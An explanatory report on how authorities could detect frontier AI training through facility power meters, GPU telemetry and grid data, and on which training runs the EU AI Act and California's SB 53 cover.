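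A power meter outside the operator's control might help monitors distinguish training from inference. In October 2026, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham) tested this idea, which relies on the power swings that synchronized training causes. In the study's simulations, the swings repeat about once a second, and power falls by around 30% while the chips exchange gradients. Inference has no such steady rhythm because the mix of users' requests keeps changing.

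The rhythm of a real training run drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so the detector has to follow it. It cuts a five-minute power recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds each. In each piece, it measures how far every frequency stands out above the typical level, on a logarithmic scale. It then searches for the path through the pieces, one frequency per piece, with the highest score:

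score = (sum of contrasts − sum of frequency jumps) / number of pieces

The detector counts frequency jumps in steps of 1/16 hertz. Training scores high because one strong frequency moves slowly from piece to piece. In noise, the strongest frequency jumps around, which cancels much of the score. In one example, an inference workload scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91 for classifying a workload as training.

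When the operator concealed nothing, the detector found 96 to 100% of training runs, depending on how much the rhythm drifted, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test that looks for a fixed frequency found 98% of runs without drift but only 23% with moderate drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so ordinary smart meters, which usually record every 15 minutes or every hour, would be too slow.

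At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute recording, a site that never trained anything would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 recordings. Kimpson and colleagues reduced this by combining the evidence from a whole day. With this method, only three of 2,000 simulated facilities without a large training run set off an alarm.

All of these results come from simulated data. Published measurements support the simulation of training, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the simulation of inference themselves and haven't checked it against real power recordings. They plan to test the detector at a real facility with many chips but haven't yet. Readings from a single GPU can't replace that test, because one GPU has nothing to exchange data with, and its power varied by only about 0.4% during a step. Other machines with a regular cycle could also cause false alarms. Real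 training steps can be much slower than the simulated ones, as in Nvidia's DeepSeek-V3 example, where a step took 23 seconds, so a practical detector would have to cover a wider range of cycle lengths.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, recorded once a second. Using data from 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, it identified training with 98.2% accuracy but wrongly flagged about 3% of runs that involved no training. The largest machines in the study had eight GPUs. Regulators would also have to trust readings from chips in the operator's possession, so the chips would need hardware that prevents tampering.

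Parshall's study looks for undeclared computing sites. With cooling, a group of 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 average American homes. Utilities have found loads of that size before. BC Hydro, in British Columbia, compared readings from about 9,000 devices on its network to locate cannabis farms that were stealing electricity, and cut the theft by more than 80%. Each farm used an estimated 20 to 40 kilowatts. Parshall estimates that a search of the whole United States would, in many scenarios, require roughly 30,000 physical inspections a year, about as many as the country's workplace safety agency carries out.

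| | Facility power meter | Chip telemetry | Grid monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is a known site training a model? | Is this GPU training a model? | Is there a site that nobody declared? |
| Evidence so far | Simulations | Real GPUs, up to eight per machine | Meter data, building surveys and past utility cases |
| What authorities need | Their own meter at the site | Readings the operator can't alter | Data from utilities, then inspections |

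Grid data can lead an inspector to a building but can't show what is inside it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says this is also true of larger sites. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, and a 2023 estimate found that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceeded that. Many of them had nothing to do with AI.

### Which training runs do the laws cover?

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. It defines anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, as a "frontier developer." The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law separately classifies those with annual revenue above $500 million as large frontier developers.

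The table lists the main reporting duties. The California entries draw on Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), ZwillGen (2025) and LegiPlex.

| Who reports | What | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| EU: provider of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP | That the model has crossed the threshold or will cross it, within two weeks of knowing | European Commission |
| EU: the same provider | Serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office |
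| California: every frontier developer | A report on each new frontier model, with its release date, intended uses and restrictions | The public |
| California: every frontier developer | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| California: large frontier developers | A safety framework, updated every year | The public |
| California: large frontier developers | Assessments of catastrophic risk | The state |

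A US executive order from October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but the government rescinded it in January 2025.

Both current thresholds are far below the frontier. Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was five times the Californian threshold and 50 times the European one. About 16,000 H100s at 40% of their 8-bit peak could do 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, and the site would need roughly 27 megawatts. A run at the European threshold would need a tenth of the chips and power over the same period. Epoch AI's database often misses sites this small, so authorities depend on developers to calculate and report their own compute. This probably works for the leading companies, whose landlords, lenders and employees also know roughly how much compute they use, but authorities have little to check a less prominent developer's report against.

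### Can better algorithms make the thresholds obsolete?

If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, today's largest models will eventually fall below the thresholds. The largest run at the end of 2026 probably takes about 50 times the Californian threshold. A developer could train an equally capable model without crossing the threshold after

ln 50 / ln 3 = 3.6 years

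The same model would drop below the European threshold after 5.7 years. Chips would also have become cheaper and more efficient by then, so the training run would need a much smaller site.

Compute thresholds are more useful as an early warning than as a lasting limit. Lawmakers could lower the threshold by two-thirds every year to keep up with better algorithms, but it would soon cover university projects and small companies. Still, a new ability usually appears first in models trained with a great deal of compute, at large sites and by companies that the laws already cover. Authorities then have a few years to study the risks and prepare before many others can reproduce the ability. How useful this warning is depends on how fast algorithms improve, which is much less certain than how fast chips do.

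### Inference and shared sites

Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that deployed models are much harder to track than training. A single copy of a model needs little hardware. DeepSeek-V3, for example, fits on one eight-GPU Nvidia B200 server, which is rated at about 14 kilowatts. A model can also get better results by generating more text before it answers, but the legal thresholds don't count that compute because they apply only to training.

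Large-scale use is still visible. If each copy had its own server, 10,000 copies of DeepSeek-V3 would draw about 140 megawatts before cooling, which would require a large data center or several smaller ones. Authorities could notice a company running huge numbers of AI agents, but they would have almost no chance of noticing one stolen copy. Reinforcement learning may make training harder to distinguish from serving users, because the chips spend much of each training step generating answers.

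Many data centers also have several users. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they train on. Even at the Omaha site, where Google owns the chips, Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind's use as speculative. A meter at the entrance to a shared building measures all users' combined power use, so it can't easily show which customer is training a model.

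A company that rents out chips knows who its customers are and how many chips each one has. Rahman and Tajdari describe proposals to require cloud companies to keep these records and check what customers do. Debt financing also helps with monitoring, since lenders want to know who will pay the rent. Sharing a site among customers makes it harder to interpret from outside, but at least two companies then have records of the same computing.

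Training spread over smaller sites is harder to see and less efficient.

### Who could see what?

| Activity | Visible from public evidence now | With inspections, meters or company records | Still hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a large data center | Location, construction dates and approximate power | Exact number and type of chips | |
| Moving chips between countries | Approximate national totals | Where individual chips are | Smuggled chips that never appear in records |
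| Training a frontier model | Which companies have enough compute | Which site is training, and for whom | What the model will be able to do |
| Training a smaller model | Very little | Declared runs and customers of cooperating cloud companies | Runs at sites that nobody has declared |
| Using a model | Large data centers that could serve many users | Total use at a given site | Single copies on ordinary servers |

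Most of the monitoring doesn't exist yet, but building it would take fewer inspectors than one might expect from the world's thousands of data centers. The roughly 100 sites in Epoch AI's database hold about 46% of the world's AI compute, and most of them are in the United States. A single government could therefore put meters on a large share of the hardware used for frontier training. It would first have to test, at a real data center, whether those meters can detect a training run.
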